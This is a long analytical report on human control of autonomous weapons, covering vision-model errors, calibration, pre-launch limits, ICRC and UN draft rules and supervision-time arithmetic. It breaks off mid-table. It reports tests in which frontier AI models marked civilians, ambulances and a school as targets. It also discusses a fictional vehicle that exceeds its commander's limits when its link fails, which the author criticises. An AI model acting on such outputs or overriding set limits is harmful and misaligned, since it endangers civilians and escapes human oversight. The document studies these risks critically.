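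Opponents can also cause errors on purpose. Researchers have put small stickers on a stop sign and made the vision systems of self-driving cars read it as a speed limit sign. A team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology 3D-printed a turtle that an image classifier labelled a rifle. The ICRC acknowledged that such tricks are not always easy, because they have to work from different angles and distances, and one that fools one program may not fool another. It thought a person checking live video could catch some of them, although researchers have found that altered images may fool people too.

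The ICRC also doubted that users can learn much from confidence scores. If a car's software labels an object "89% stop sign", it is unclear what that figure means for safety, whether 99.9% would be enough, and how anyone could confirm that the system had reached that level.

### How newer models cope with snow, rain and poor video

Image recognition models can now describe a scene and reason about it, so the claim that machines have no understanding of context is weaker than it was. Tests on military images suggest that reliability in bad conditions has improved less.

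Van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues at the Dutch research institute TNO tested nine vision-language models, plus versions they had trained further, on pictures of 18 types of military vehicle (*Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification*, 2025). They covered growing parts of each picture with grey patches to imitate obstacles, rain and snow. Fine, scattered cover, which breaks up the whole vehicle, reduced accuracy more than large blocks, which leave parts of it intact. With about 80% of the picture covered, one strong model lost 22 percentage points of accuracy to vertical bars and 60 to imitation rain.

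Further training can greatly raise a model's accuracy in good conditions while barely improving it in bad ones. Training the last layer of one model on military vehicles raised its accuracy on clear pictures from 55.6% to 88.0%, but its average accuracy in snow rose only from about 30% to about 32%. These snow averages are calculated from the model's robustness score, which is its average accuracy over all levels of snow divided by its accuracy on clear pictures. That score fell from 54% to 36%. A test on clear pictures alone would not have shown how little the model improved in snow.

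Larger models did better. The best one recognised 88.5% of the clear pictures and was the most robust, but even it lost accuracy under every kind of cover. The snow and rain were artificial, and the team ran each evaluation only once, so the pattern is more reliable than the exact figures.

Accuracy on real footage varies similarly. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, also from TNO, Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026) used one of the stronger models from the earlier study to classify vehicles in three public videos from Ukraine. The model was right 81% of the time in the first video, 45% in the second and 88% in the third. The set held only 289 images, but an assessor who had seen only the first and third videos would have expected about 85% in the second. The researchers attribute the difference to video quality, which an operator can at least see on the screen.

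Vals AI's *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026) describes tests of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones. The models marked targets in drone images, most of them computer-generated, and in real satellite images. In the drone images they often marked civilians, ambulances, and soldiers who were surrendering or incapacitated. In satellite images of Minab, in Iran, many marked a primary school beside a military complex. Vals AI did not measure targeting accuracy, so the tests give no error rate. They also don't show whether a model failed to recognise an ambulance, which better vision would correct, or recognised it and marked it anyway.

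### What a confidence score is worth

If a machine's confidence scores were dependable, an operator could concentrate on the doubtful cases. Maven, the American military's main targeting platform, already attaches such scores to the objects it detects, according to Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare*.

A model is well calibrated if it is right about 90% of the time when it reports 90% confidence. Researchers measure calibration by the average gap between confidence and accuracy. On a general test of image understanding, *Instinct vs. Reflection* (2026) found gaps of 0.04 to 0.05 for closed commercial models. The gap was 0.38 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model that gave many of its wrong answers the highest confidence. Small models are the most likely to fit on a drone's own computer, so the larger gap may be more relevant to weapons that operate without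 a radio link.

Bad images make calibration worse. *Ranking-Aware Calibration for Reliable Multimodal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites analyses in which the gap between stated certainty and correctness widened sharply as image quality fell. *VL-Calibration* (2026) found that the most common cause of confident errors was the model reporting features that were not in the picture. The rest came from prior assumptions about what the image would show. Camouflage and smoke seem likely to cause more errors of both kinds.

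In 2021, an experimental US Air Force targeting system was right about 25% of the time in real conditions, while its confidence rating was 90%, according to a Military Times article on the Air Force Times website. Major General Daniel Simpson called it "confidently wrong" and blamed unsuitable training data.

Even a perfectly calibrated score can mislead when the detector is used in a new place. Suppose developers calibrate a detector on images in which half the vehicles are military, and it gives one vehicle a score of 90%, or odds of nine to one. In the area with 50 military vehicles among 10,000, the odds before looking are 1 to 199. The same visual evidence raises them to about 1 to 22, so the chance that the vehicle is military is roughly 4%, but the operator still sees "90%" unless someone has corrected the score for the new area.

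### Whether explanations help the supervisor

The most common way to explain an image model's output is a heatmap showing which parts of the picture influenced it most. Van Woerden's team used heatmaps to investigate the failures in rain. In clear pictures, the model relied on the vehicle. When imitation rain covered 20% of the picture, the highlighted area began to spread into the background, and at 70% most of it was off the vehicle.

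An engineer can learn from this that the model is no longer using the right evidence. But the work is slow because, as Alblas and colleagues point out, someone has to inspect and interpret many heatmaps to find a pattern. They tried to speed it up with software that groups similar images and describes what each group has in common. On military images, the descriptions of different groups overlapped, and the researchers concluded that the results do not yet justify fully automated checking.

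Explanations such as heatmaps are more useful before deployment than during an attack. A heatmap centred on a vehicle doesn't show whether the vehicle is a troop carrier or a bus, and an operator with ten seconds has little time to interpret it.

### What armed forces and developers say

In February 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, stated that frontier AI systems "are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". It wrote that such weapons may prove critical for national defence, and it did not object to them in principle. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, added that without proper oversight the systems could not match the critical judgment of trained troops.

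Anthropic issued the statement during a contract dispute. According to Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026), the Pentagon wanted to use the models "for any lawful purpose", and under secretary Emil Michael accused Amodei of wanting to control the American military. They disagreed over who sets the limits on the models' use, and no public figures on how often the models are wrong came out of the dispute. Newer models have come out since February, but the errors Vals AI found in November give no reason to think the problem has gone away.

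In older Pentagon data, published in 2024, Maven correctly identified about 60% of objects, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's rate fell below 30%. Software has improved since then, so these figures probably understate Maven's current accuracy. However, TNO found a similar drop in bad conditions with newer models.

Ukrainian manufacturers are cautious about automatic targeting because it misses camouflaged targets. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs the drone company Aero Center, told Military Times that it captures fewer than half of targets for this reason. He considers it effective in large offensives, where targets are in the open, and wants to make drones more autonomous. For now, an operator at Aero Center gives the final command to strike, to protect civilians, and every other Ukrainian drone company that spoke to Military Times said it did the same.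 Their caution is more persuasive than a campaign group's because they have a commercial interest in autonomy.

Errors also arise well before a weapon is involved. In spring 2026, an American analyst used a language model to produce an intelligence report that a Chinese ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The military began planning to act on the report, which was false (Lillis and Cohen, 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*).

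Shoker and Dorsey (2026) argue in *Testing the Limits* that developers' tests reveal little about such uses. Companies mostly test models in calm, controlled conditions, while a targeting cell works fast, under stress and within a hierarchy. They want states to test the whole arrangement of model, data, screens, operators and commanders before deployment. The base-rate example leads to the same conclusion, because the detector's error rates alone did not determine what happened in the area.

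### Whether machines err less than tired soldiers

Defenders of autonomous weapons reply that a machine needs only to make fewer mistakes than the people it replaces. People do make terrible mistakes. *Out of three or four in a room* describes a strike on a car that killed only civilians, seven of them children, after analysts misinterpreted intelligence that included eight hours of drone video. In Gaza on 16 July 2014, Israeli drone operators mistook several young children for Hamas operatives, and the attack killed four of them.

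The bombing of the school in Minab in February 2026, which killed at least 168 people, also seems to have begun with a human failure. Former military officials blamed out-of-date information that people had entered into Maven. A better image classifier would not have helped if nobody used it to check the coordinates. The frontier models that marked the same school in Vals AI's tests might not have caught the error either.

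The Maven figures come closest to a direct comparison, and in them the human analysts did better than the machine. But the figures are inconclusive because they are old, don't show how tired the analysts were, and measure correct identifications rather than civilians wrongly flagged.

A fair trial would give the same task to soldiers, to the machine, and to soldiers working with the machine. The images would come from the places where the weapon is to operate, in good and bad weather, and would show civilians in realistic proportions. The soldiers would be as tired as they are in war, and a separate team would try to deceive both them and the machine. The trial would also have to be large. If soldiers wrongly flagged 2% of civilian vehicles and the machine 1%, the trial would need about 2,300 civilian vehicles per group, by a standard calculation, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

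Average error rates would still not show how errors are distributed. A thousand drones with the same software will tend to make the same mistake, while two exhausted soldiers may make different ones. An enemy who discovers the drones' shared mistake can exploit it in all of them. Shoker and Dorsey describe the public evidence that AI reduces civilian casualties as poor. Records from real wars would also need careful reading, because total deaths could rise even if deaths per strike fell, since the software lets armies strike far more targets.

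If the machine won such a trial, commanders would have a good reason to use it, but its supervisor might still be unable to tell which of its decisions to stop. Testers could measure this ability directly during the trial by showing operators new images and asking them to predict the machine's answer.

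## Set limits before launch: targets, area, duration and surroundings

Even when commanders cannot predict exactly what a weapon will do, they can restrict it before launch by narrowing the target profile, marking out a small area, setting a short time limit and choosing a place without civilians. These limits do not depend on a radio link or quick human reactions, so they also work for a drone that nobody can supervise.

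### Limits on the weapon, its surroundings and the operator's role

SIPRI and the ICRC jointly published *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020) after a workshop in Stockholm in June 2019, where experts discussed fictional but realistic attacks on land, at sea and in the air. No single set of limits suited every attack, so Boulanin and colleagues sort the possible measures into controls on the weapon, controls on its surroundings, and controls through the interaction between human and machine.

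Controls on the weapon restrict what it can attack, where and for how long. Users can limit it to one type of target, such as tanks, and make the target profile specific enough to exclude similar civilian vehicles. They can enter a no-strike list of mapped schools and hospitals, confine the weapon to a set area, and choose how many munitions it carries. A fail-safe can make it stop, return or destroy itself if it leaves the area, exceeds its time limit or malfunctions.

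Controls on the surroundings are meant to keep civilians and the weapon apart. Armed forces declare and enforce exclusion zones at sea and in the air. On land they use fences, warning signs and spoken warnings. But fences and signs did little to protect civilians around minefields.

Controls through human-machine interaction let a trained person watch the weapon, intervene and switch it off. One person may not be enough. Boulanin and colleagues cite a formula by Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke for the number of people that safe operation requires:

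people = vehicles + payloads + 1.

The extra person is a safety officer. Ten drones with one payload each would need 21 people. An army that buys drones to save on operators is unlikely to provide that many, so control has to depend more on limits on the weapon and its surroundings.

Tighter control of one kind can partly make up for weaker control of another. If the enemy can jam the link to the weapon, the commander needs a narrower target profile and a fail-safe. If missiles arrive too fast for a person to judge, the commander needs stricter control of the airspace. Boulanin and colleagues accept that a weapon aimed at objects might not need supervision in a few narrow circumstances. For a weapon aimed at people, they think limits on the weapon and its surroundings are unlikely to be enough, because a soldier can surrender at any moment.

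A proposed two-part test for the whole combination requires the user to have "reasonable certainty" about the weapon's effects in the specific place of use, and to exercise judgement and intent in the specific attack. The proposal does not put a number on reasonable certainty.

A narrow profile can't meet this test alone, because it describes physical features and the legal test depends on how an object is used. A truck that carries ammunition in the morning and a family in the afternoon has the same shape and much the same heat pattern on both trips.

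### The ICRC's two bans

The ICRC had long left open whether limits on autonomy should take the form of law, policy or shared practice. On 12 May 2021, it asked states to adopt legally binding rules that ban two kinds of autonomous weapon and limit all the others (ICRC, 2021).

One ban would cover unpredictable weapons, meaning those whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. This would include a weapon that changes its own targeting criteria during use, because its users could not reasonably anticipate what would trigger a strike.

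The other ban would cover weapons that target people. The ICRC argues that no standard profile can capture all the ways people surrender, react to wounds and take part in fighting, and that a person's legal status can change between launch and strike. It also objects on ethical grounds to reducing a human life to sensor data.

All other autonomous weapons would face limits on:

- the type of target, for example only objects that are military by nature, such as radars and warships;
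- the duration, area and scale of use;
- the situation, for example only places without civilians;
- the human-machine interaction, so that a person can supervise effectively and intervene in time.

Both bans leave difficult cases. The ICRC itself says that every autonomous weapon is unpredictable to some degree, so the scope of the ban on unpredictable weapons depends heavily on what "sufficiently" means. The ban on targeting people would not clearly cover an attack on a truck with a driver inside. If the drone in Zaporizhzhia did select a propane tank, that ban would not have covered the attack, but limiting targets to objects that are military by nature would have ruled it out.

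The ICRC also rejects the argument that machines might follow the law better than people. It wants to compare people who choose their specific targets with people who use weapons that find targets for them, and it concludes that autonomy makes it harder to foresee and limit an attack's effects. This is the right comparison, because people are responsible in both cases. But the ICRC offers no data for its conclusion, and a fair trial of the kind described above could in principle contradict it.

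### How area and time add up

According to the ICRC, the commander's judgement is more likely to no longer fit the circumstances if the attack lasts longer, covers a larger area, allows more strikes or takes place in busier surroundings. A calculation with invented numbers shows how these factors multiply.

A munition is searching for military trucks. The area contains two civilian vehicles per square kilometre, and new ones replace them every hour. The software wrongly matches one civilian vehicle in a thousand to its target profile, a false-match rate of 0.1%. The expected number of wrongful triggers is the number of civilian vehicles the weapon encounters times the false-match rate:

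expected wrongful triggers = vehicles per km² per hour × km² × hours × false-match rate.

In one hour over 50 square kilometres, the munition encounters 100 civilian vehicles, which gives 100 × 0.001 = 0.1 expected wrongful triggers. The chance of at least one is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 10%.

| Area | Duration | Civilian vehicles encountered | Expected wrongful triggers | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
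| 50 km² | 1 hour | 100 | 0.1 | about 10% |
| 50 km² | 6 hours | 600 | 0.6 | about 45% |
| 5 km² | 30 minutes | 5 | 0.005 | about 0.5% |

The software is the same in every row. Between the second row and the third, the commander cut the area to a tenth and the time to a twelfth, so the expected number of false matches fell by a factor of 120. To achieve this over the larger area and longer time, developers would have to reduce the false-match rate to one in 120,000. By the rule of three, showing that they had done so would take a test on about 360,000 civilian vehicles with no false matches, which is much harder than setting a map boundary and a timer.

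But a smaller search also finds fewer real targets. If military trucks are spread as evenly as civilian vehicles, the munition will also encounter 120 times fewer of them, and the ratio of wrongful to rightful strikes will not improve. The ratio improves only if the commander knows where the military trucks are and draws the small area around them.

A limit on each attack does not limit the total risk over a campaign. If the army repeated the one-hour attack every day for 30 days, the expected number of wrongful triggers would be 3, and the chance of at least one would be about 95%. An assessor should therefore ask how often the army plans to use the weapon.

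The arithmetic depends on several assumptions, and most of the likely failures make the result worse.

| Assumption | How it can fail | Effect on the six-hour figure of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic is steady | 1,000 cars cross the area, carrying people who are fleeing the fighting | Rises to 1.6 |
| The false-match rate stays at 0.1% | Snow or dust raises it to 1% | Rises to 6 |
| The weapon encounters only vehicles that arrive after launch | It also checks the 100 already there | Rises to 0.7 |
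| The weapon checks each vehicle once | It circles and checks each one ten times | Rises to about 6 at most |
| Errors are independent | Aid trucks that resemble the target travel in convoys of six | Stays at 0.6, but as a 10% chance of six strikes together |
| The weapon can strike repeatedly | It has one warhead | Falls to 0.45 or less |
| Nobody intervenes | A supervisor stops some wrongful attacks | Falls |

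The calculation also leaves out civilians harmed because they are near a real military truck. In a town, these civilians could easily outnumber the people in wrongly matched vehicles.

No rule states what probability of a wrongful strike is acceptable. A commander could hardly claim reasonable certainty with a 45% chance of attacking a civilian vehicle by mistake. At 0.5% the claim is at least arguable, if the estimates of traffic and false matches come from the place and season of the attack. An assessor who asks for those two estimates and gets no answer can conclude that the commander did not know the risk.

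### Whether the software itself counts as human control

Limits set before launch, like the weapon's software, are human decisions that take effect later. McFarland bases an argument on this point in *Autonomous control is human control*, a post on the ICRC's blog that followed a meeting in Melbourne in March 2018. The post does not express the ICRC's own position.

McFarland reasons that people write the software, including any method by which it learns. Unless it malfunctions, the software determines when the weapon attacks. A computer is an object and cannot make decisions as a person does, so nobody hands a decision over to it. An army that uses an autonomous weapon has replaced a decision made during the attack with a procedure that people set earlier.

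On this view, control is meaningful if the technical and human measures together keep the operation within the commander's intent and the law. That may or may not require an operator to watch the weapon. McFarland adds that people who want a human involved for other reasons, such as the dignity of those attacked, should demand that as a separate requirement and not call it control.

The argument is useful because it focuses on results. In the munition example, a boundary and a timer could prevent more wrongful strikes than a tired supervisor. But the programmer who wrote the procedure did not know about the road, the afternoon or the trucks involved in this attack, and the law requires a judgement about this particular attack. For that reason, Boulanin and colleagues hold that human involvement at earlier stages cannot replace control at the point of use. Emily Defina, a legal adviser at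 the ICRC, takes the same view in Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control*, and suggests that armed forces may need to design and use these weapons at human speed.

Learned software weakens the argument further, because its engineers specify only how it should learn and not what it will attack. When a reader of the post objected that programmers cannot foresee what a machine will learn, McFarland replied that developers would have to restrict the range of behaviour it could learn and verify the result. McFarland left open whether developers must anticipate every change or only keep the behaviour within acceptable limits, and whether each significant new behaviour needs a new legal review.

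A landmine's pressure plate also carries out a procedure that people laid down earlier, but the person who buried the mine has no say over who steps on it. Calling the mechanism human control therefore establishes little. McFarland could fairly answer that a mine fails the other half of the test, since its user cannot keep its effects within the law. But then whether a weapon passes depends on what its user knows about the surroundings, regardless of who wrote the software.

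### Orders given in advance

Two proposals called "meaningful human command" try to bring the commander's knowledge into the procedure. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) models one on advance care directives, in which patients decide how doctors should treat them if they can no longer decide for themselves. A commander would sign an "advance control directive" before sending out a machine that acts too fast, or too slowly, for a person to follow.

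Preparing the directive would take much longer than signing it. The commander would work with lawyers, engineers and operational experts and rehearse the mission in simulation. The simulation would slow down fast systems and speed up slow ones so that a person could judge each decision. The directive would record what the machine can do, the terrain and weather it needs, the missions the commander authorises, the legal obligations, who is responsible for what, and what the machine must log for later review. An assessor can also use Devitt's condition that a commander who received only part of the relevant information did not freely authorise what followed, and so cannot bear full responsibility.

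Devitt reports the main evidence against the idea. Medical directives have often failed to affect the outcomes that matter, because conditions near the end of life change quickly and few people can discuss every possibility in advance. War changes at least as quickly, and the enemy tries to create situations that nobody planned for. Devitt replies that machines, unlike patients, do not change their minds, and that people can restrict them to functions they can plan for. This approach works best for narrow tasks. Devitt does not say in the chapter which weapons or limits would be acceptable, only that any justified use should have a directive.

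In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) propose giving the machine more freedom. They draw on mission command, in which a commander states a mission's purpose and limits and lets subordinates decide how to achieve it. They argue that constant human control slows an army down and gives the enemy a radio link to attack, while command matches the way armed forces already assign responsibility.

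Hepworth and colleagues give a fictional example in which a commander sends a wounded soldier to hospital in a self-driving vehicle, with orders to report back if a change of route would add more than 5% to the journey time. A fallen tree then forces a 7% detour. The vehicle sends a request for guidance, but it doesn't get through, so the vehicle takes the detour anyway. The commander learns of this partway through and approves it. They present this as a success because the vehicle served the commander's larger purpose.

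This behaviour is reasonable for a vehicle carrying a casualty, but in a weapon it would remove the protection that the limits provide. A munition authorised to search five square kilometres could lose its link, follow a truck into the next village and strike it there, because its mission was to destroy trucks. The commander could approve the strike only afterwards, when it could not be undone. Although the two proposals share a name, Devitt's directive does not allow the machine to depart from the authorised actions, whereas the vehicle in the evacuation story relaxes its limits exactly when nobody can supervise it.

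Hepworth and colleagues also disagree with the ICRC about prediction. They say that predicting a machine's actions may not always be possible, and they want to shape how it decides through constraints and preferences. The ICRC would ban a weapon whose effects its users cannot sufficiently predict. Limits on area and time could narrow this disagreement, but only if the machine cannot relax them. A commander who can't predict the machine's choices may still be able to foresee the worst it could do inside a small, empty area.

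### When the situation changes after launch

Suppose a commander sends a munition to search for enemy supply trucks for six hours and tries to foresee every change in a directive.

The crew of one truck might surrender by stopping, climbing out and raising their hands. The directive could forbid an attack on a parked truck with people standing beside it, if the sensors can recognise that. This rule would not cover a crew that hung a shirt from the window and kept driving towards the commander's own lines. Boulanin and colleagues point out that even a weapon programmed to recognise a white flag would lack a person's ability to adapt to the circumstances, or to show mercy that the law does not require.

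Civilians may also arrive. For example, a bus might park beside a second truck and its passengers get out to buy food. The directive could cancel any attack if more than a set number of people are nearby, but the munition would have to count them, including those still hidden under the roof of the bus. It would also have to apply a limit that the commander chose before knowing how valuable this truck would be.

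A third truck goes back to the farmer the enemy took it from. The ICRC gives a similar example, a civilian vehicle that the enemy has stopped using by the time of the strike. The truck looks the same as before, so no rule in the software would help. Only someone with information from another source and a working link to the weapon could call off the attack.

Software rules and directives can therefore deal only with changes that someone foresaw and the sensors can detect. A short time limit reduces the risk from every kind of change, including those nobody foresaw. If changes that made a strike unlawful occurred once every twelve hours on average (an invented rate), the chance of at least one would be about 39% during a six-hour search and 4% during a half-hour one.

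### What the UN draft says about limits

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particularly harmful arms. A group of governmental experts, the GGE on LAWS, drafts possible rules and decides by consensus. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, contains wording the group had provisionally agreed on, but no part was final until the whole text was.

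The draft prohibits using an autonomous weapon if its effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law of armed conflict requires. It also calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and lists measures by which states should ensure it:

- A human assesses the legal obligations, within a responsible chain of command.
- Those responsible limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks the weapon can carry out alone.
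- The system cannot significantly change its mission parameters without a human, including by learning during use.
- People can deactivate the weapon in time, or it can deactivate or destroy itself.
- The weapon stays within a defined perimeter and attacks only military objects.

The draft includes most of the measures proposed by SIPRI and the ICRC in some form. A weapon that overrode its limits, as the evacuation vehicle did, would be inconsistent with the rule on mission parameters. But the list uses "should" and sets no maximum area or duration, so a six-hour search over 50 square kilometres could comply. The draft doesn't ban weapons that target people. Read literally, its restriction to military objects would exclude them, but this is only a recommendation.

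States also disagree about whether the passage on control adds anything to existing law. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, the group's chair moved it from the part that restates existing law to the part on obligations specific to these weapons. But in the United Nations transcript of the September 2026 session, Turkey's delegate says that the references to control set no new legal standard and do not require constant direct human control.

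The 2026 revision kept the core of the December text. ICRC (2026) supported the revision's ban on weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit, as well as a paragraph that requires predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a statement delivered on 1 September, lists four elements of the paragraph on human control: the chain of command, the operational limits, human control over changes to targets and mission, and deactivation. It does not list the separate rule about a perimeter and military objects, although the operational limits still cover space and type of target. Human Rights Watch urged states to adopt the draft and, in later negotiations, to add a ban on targeting people.

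### The review conference of November 2026

Those negotiations have not begun. The treaty's members met in Geneva from 16 November for a review conference that could have started them. Nicole van Rooijen of the campaign group Stop Killer Robots said that only about a dozen states opposed a binding instrument, including the United States, Israel and Russia (Edwards, 2026, *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*). The campaign counted 130 in favour. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, called for bans similar to the two the ICRC proposed in 2021.

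Under the consensus rule, a few opponents were enough to block agreement. Le Poidevin (2026), in *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons*, reported on the opening day that the two countries were likely to resist. ThePrint reported in March that both argue existing law is sufficient. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, writes that Russia blocked the agenda on the first day and at the end refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report.

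On 21 November, states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) calls the agreement watered down and says it leaves open whether the rules will be legally binding. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the lack of a treaty mandate to American and Russian opposition. The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference did not agree on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

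The American and Russian argument has some merit, because the law of armed conflict already forbids attacks whose effects the attacker cannot limit as the law requires. But neither existing law nor the UN draft gives a figure for the maximum area or search time, so an assessor has to look for those figures in the orders for the particular attack.

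## Calculate whether there is time to intervene

Limits set before launch protect people even if nobody is watching the weapon. If an army also relies on a supervisor to stop mistaken attacks, an assessor can calculate whether that supervisor would have time.

The ICRC's three conditions for supervision (situational awareness, enough time and a means of intervening) apply to a human "on the loop", someone who can stop an attack that would otherwise go ahead. The conditions affect one another, because an operator who has lost track of what the machine is doing must use some of the available time to find out.

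Definitions of meaningful human control tend to mention time without specifying how much. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) cites one that requires informed choices "within adequate timeframes". An assessor can calculate how much time is adequate for a particular weapon.

### The decision window

The decision window is the time between the machine's alert and the last moment at which a human decision can still change the outcome. For an object approaching a defended place, it is

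decision window = (detection range − last-decision range) ÷ closing speed − processing time − link delay.

The last-decision range is the distance at which the crew must decide whether to fire. It is greater than the distance at which the interceptor meets the object, because the interceptor needs time to get there. Link delay includes both the time the picture takes to reach the operator and the time the command takes to travel back.

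Suppose the battery at the air base detects objects at 15 km, must fire by the time they are 2 km away, and takes 4 seconds to process a track. These numbers are invented. The crew sits beside the launcher, so the link delay is close to zero. For objects approaching at 300 and 900 metres per second, the windows are

(15,000 − 2,000) ÷ 300 − 4 ≈ 39 seconds

(15,000 − 2,000) ÷ 900 − 4 ≈ 10 seconds.

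If a decision takes 15 seconds, the operator can supervise an attack on the slower object but not on the faster one. The limit is an object speed of about 680 metres per second.

In the second case, a faster computer would not give enough time to intervene, because the window would be only 14.4 seconds even with no processing time. Detecting the object at 19.1 km would be enough, but a more powerful radar can't always do that, because hills and the curve of the earth hide low-flying objects.

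The formula gives the best case. It assumes that the object flies straight in at a steady speed and that the machine alerts the operator as soon as it has processed the track. An object that speeds up or appears from behind a ridge leaves less time.

### How long a person needs

The 15 seconds is also an assumption. It might consist of 2 seconds to notice the alert, 7 to read the track and compare it with the flight schedule, 4 to decide and 2 to act. People can press a button in response to an expected light in about a quarter of a second, but that is a poor guide to a task where most of the time is spent understanding the situation.

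The window must be long enough for the operator to make the check that would reveal the mistake. If the operator can confirm that a track is a friendly jet only by calling the control tower, and the call takes 45 seconds, even the 39-second window is too short.

An assessor should therefore ask the army to time its own crews. A fair test would be unannounced, take place hours into a quiet shift, and include some friendly aircraft among the tracks. The time within which a crew completes 95% of its decisions correctly is a better measure than its average time. If half of a crew's decisions take longer than ten seconds, the crew will miss a ten-second deadline about half the time.

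### Several tracks at once

One operator needs 4 × 15 = 60 seconds to handle four tracks that appear together, which is longer than either speed allows. The table extends the example to slower objects.

| Closing speed | Decision window | Tracks one operator can judge in time |
|---|---|---|
| 50 m/s, like a propeller-driven attack drone | 256 s | 17 |
| 150 m/s, like a jet-powered drone | 83 s | 5 |
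| 300 m/s | 39 s | 2 |
| 900 m/s | 10 s | 0 |

More staff would solve the problem at 300 metres per second, because two operators could judge two tracks each. At 900 metres per second, adding operators would not help, because none could finish judging one track in time.

Operators are getting less time to intervene. Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, reports that Russia used dozens of jet-powered attack drones in its recent daytime raids on Ukraine. In the example, replacing propellers with jets cuts the number of tracks an operator can judge from 17 to 5.

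Tracks that arrive one after another can also overwhelm an operator. Suppose objects travelling at 300 metres per second appear at random, on average one every 20 seconds, and the operator takes 15 seconds to decide on each. The operator is busy for only three quarters of the time, but because random arrivals bunch together, a standard queueing formula gives an average wait of 22.5 seconds before the operator looks at a track. An operator who took the tracks strictly in order would start too late on about a third of them.

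One way to save time is to make a single decision for the whole group. The ICRC notes that a person may be able to intervene at more than one level, for example by stopping a particular function or by changing the machine's overall goal. The operator at the air base could order the battery to hold all fire, which takes one decision instead of four. That would save the friendly jet but expose the base to the three missiles flying beside the jet.

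### How many weapons one person can supervise

The same arithmetic applies when the operator supervises many weapons instead of many targets. If each drone needs an attack decision every ten minutes and each decision takes 15 seconds, one operator working without a pause could cover 40 drones. A thousand drones would need 25 operators. These figures are optimistic because they assume that alerts arrive evenly, and drones in the same area tend to find the same convoy at the same time. If ten alerts arrived within one minute, the operator would need two and a half minutes to decide on them all.

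"Fan-out" is engineers' term for the number of robots that one person can supervise at a required standard. It varies so much with the task, the screen and the robots' behaviour that no universal figure exists, according to research cited in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026). The paper's own two experiments, with 34 people in total, tested what happens when the number of robots suddenly changes. Participants watched seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones in four colours. One drone vanished during each clip, and afterwards participants named its colour and rated their mental effort.

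Adding or removing two or four drones between clips had no clear effect on accuracy. After an increase of eight or more, participants did worse than at the same swarm size without a jump, and after a decrease that large they did slightly better. After small decreases, participants still found the task harder than the new number of drones would explain.

Spotting a missing dot is very different from judging a target, and Hunt and colleagues point out that software could do most of this monitoring. They measured accuracy and effort but not reaction time, so their results can't replace the 15 seconds in the example. The finding about jumps still matters for air defence, where a crew may watch an empty screen for hours before a salvo arrives. A crew will probably perform better when timed with a steady flow of tracks than in a massed attack.

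Field tests also suggest that a swarm described as having "one operator" can depend on a larger team. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes five large experiments in a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The team divided the human work into five roles: a commander, an operator who turned the plan into swarm tactics, an engineer who monitored the network and the state of each robot, a field operations officer, and support staff. The commander followed events on the software but did not direct the swarm.

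Armies want autonomy partly so that they don't need so many operators. In *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, a drone developer for Ukraine's National Guard told Euromaidan Press that one operator could control strikes on several targets at once, a significant advantage for an army short of soldiers. In *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, McAuliffe (2026) says it is plausible that a battlefield will have hundreds to thousands of fully autonomous drones within a few years.

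Ukraine keeps a human in the loop for combat decisions, but Danylo Tsvok, who heads the Ukrainian defence ministry's AI centre, said that AI systems could eventually outpace people, whose presence would then slow decisions down (AsiaOne's *Ukraine's defence AI chief predicts 'new paradigm' of warfare* (2026)). He asked how people would keep up but did not offer an answer. The only options are more operators, fewer weapons, earlier warning or less checking, and less checking is the cheapest.

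### When the enemy jams the link

A jammer broadcasts noise on the frequencies that a drone and its operator use, so the operator can no longer intervene. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* is based on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and Ukrainian and American manufacturers. It describes how Russia uses portable jammers to protect valuable equipment within a radius of about 200 to 300 metres, and large generators to disrupt much wider areas. Ukraine's own jammers also interfere with its drones, and hills and buildings can block the signal even without jamming.

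Even a working link can be slow. Pilots told CSIS that delays of two to three seconds were one source of stress. In that time a truck moving at 64 km/h travels 36 to 53 metres, so the pilot is steering towards a place the truck has already left.

Autonomous final approach solves both problems, because once the pilot has locked on to a target, the drone uses its own camera and computer to steer into it. Trench Art, a publication that covers the war, dates large-scale use on short-range drones to 2025 and on longer-range fixed-wing drones to 2026. According to CSIS, autonomous navigation raises the share of successful strikes from about 10–20% to 70–80%, and one or two drones can do what would otherwise take eight or nine. Manufacturers and soldiers who want the technology supplied many of these figures, but even half the improvement would explain why armies buy it.

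How much control remains after lock-on depends on where the jamming starts. Suppose a drone flies at 25 metres per second, the pilot locks on from 1,000 metres, the link delay is 3 seconds, and the drone needs the last 50 metres to turn away. Only the lock-on distance and the delay are close to reported values.

| Jamming | Time in which the pilot can still abort | Flight time with no possible contact |
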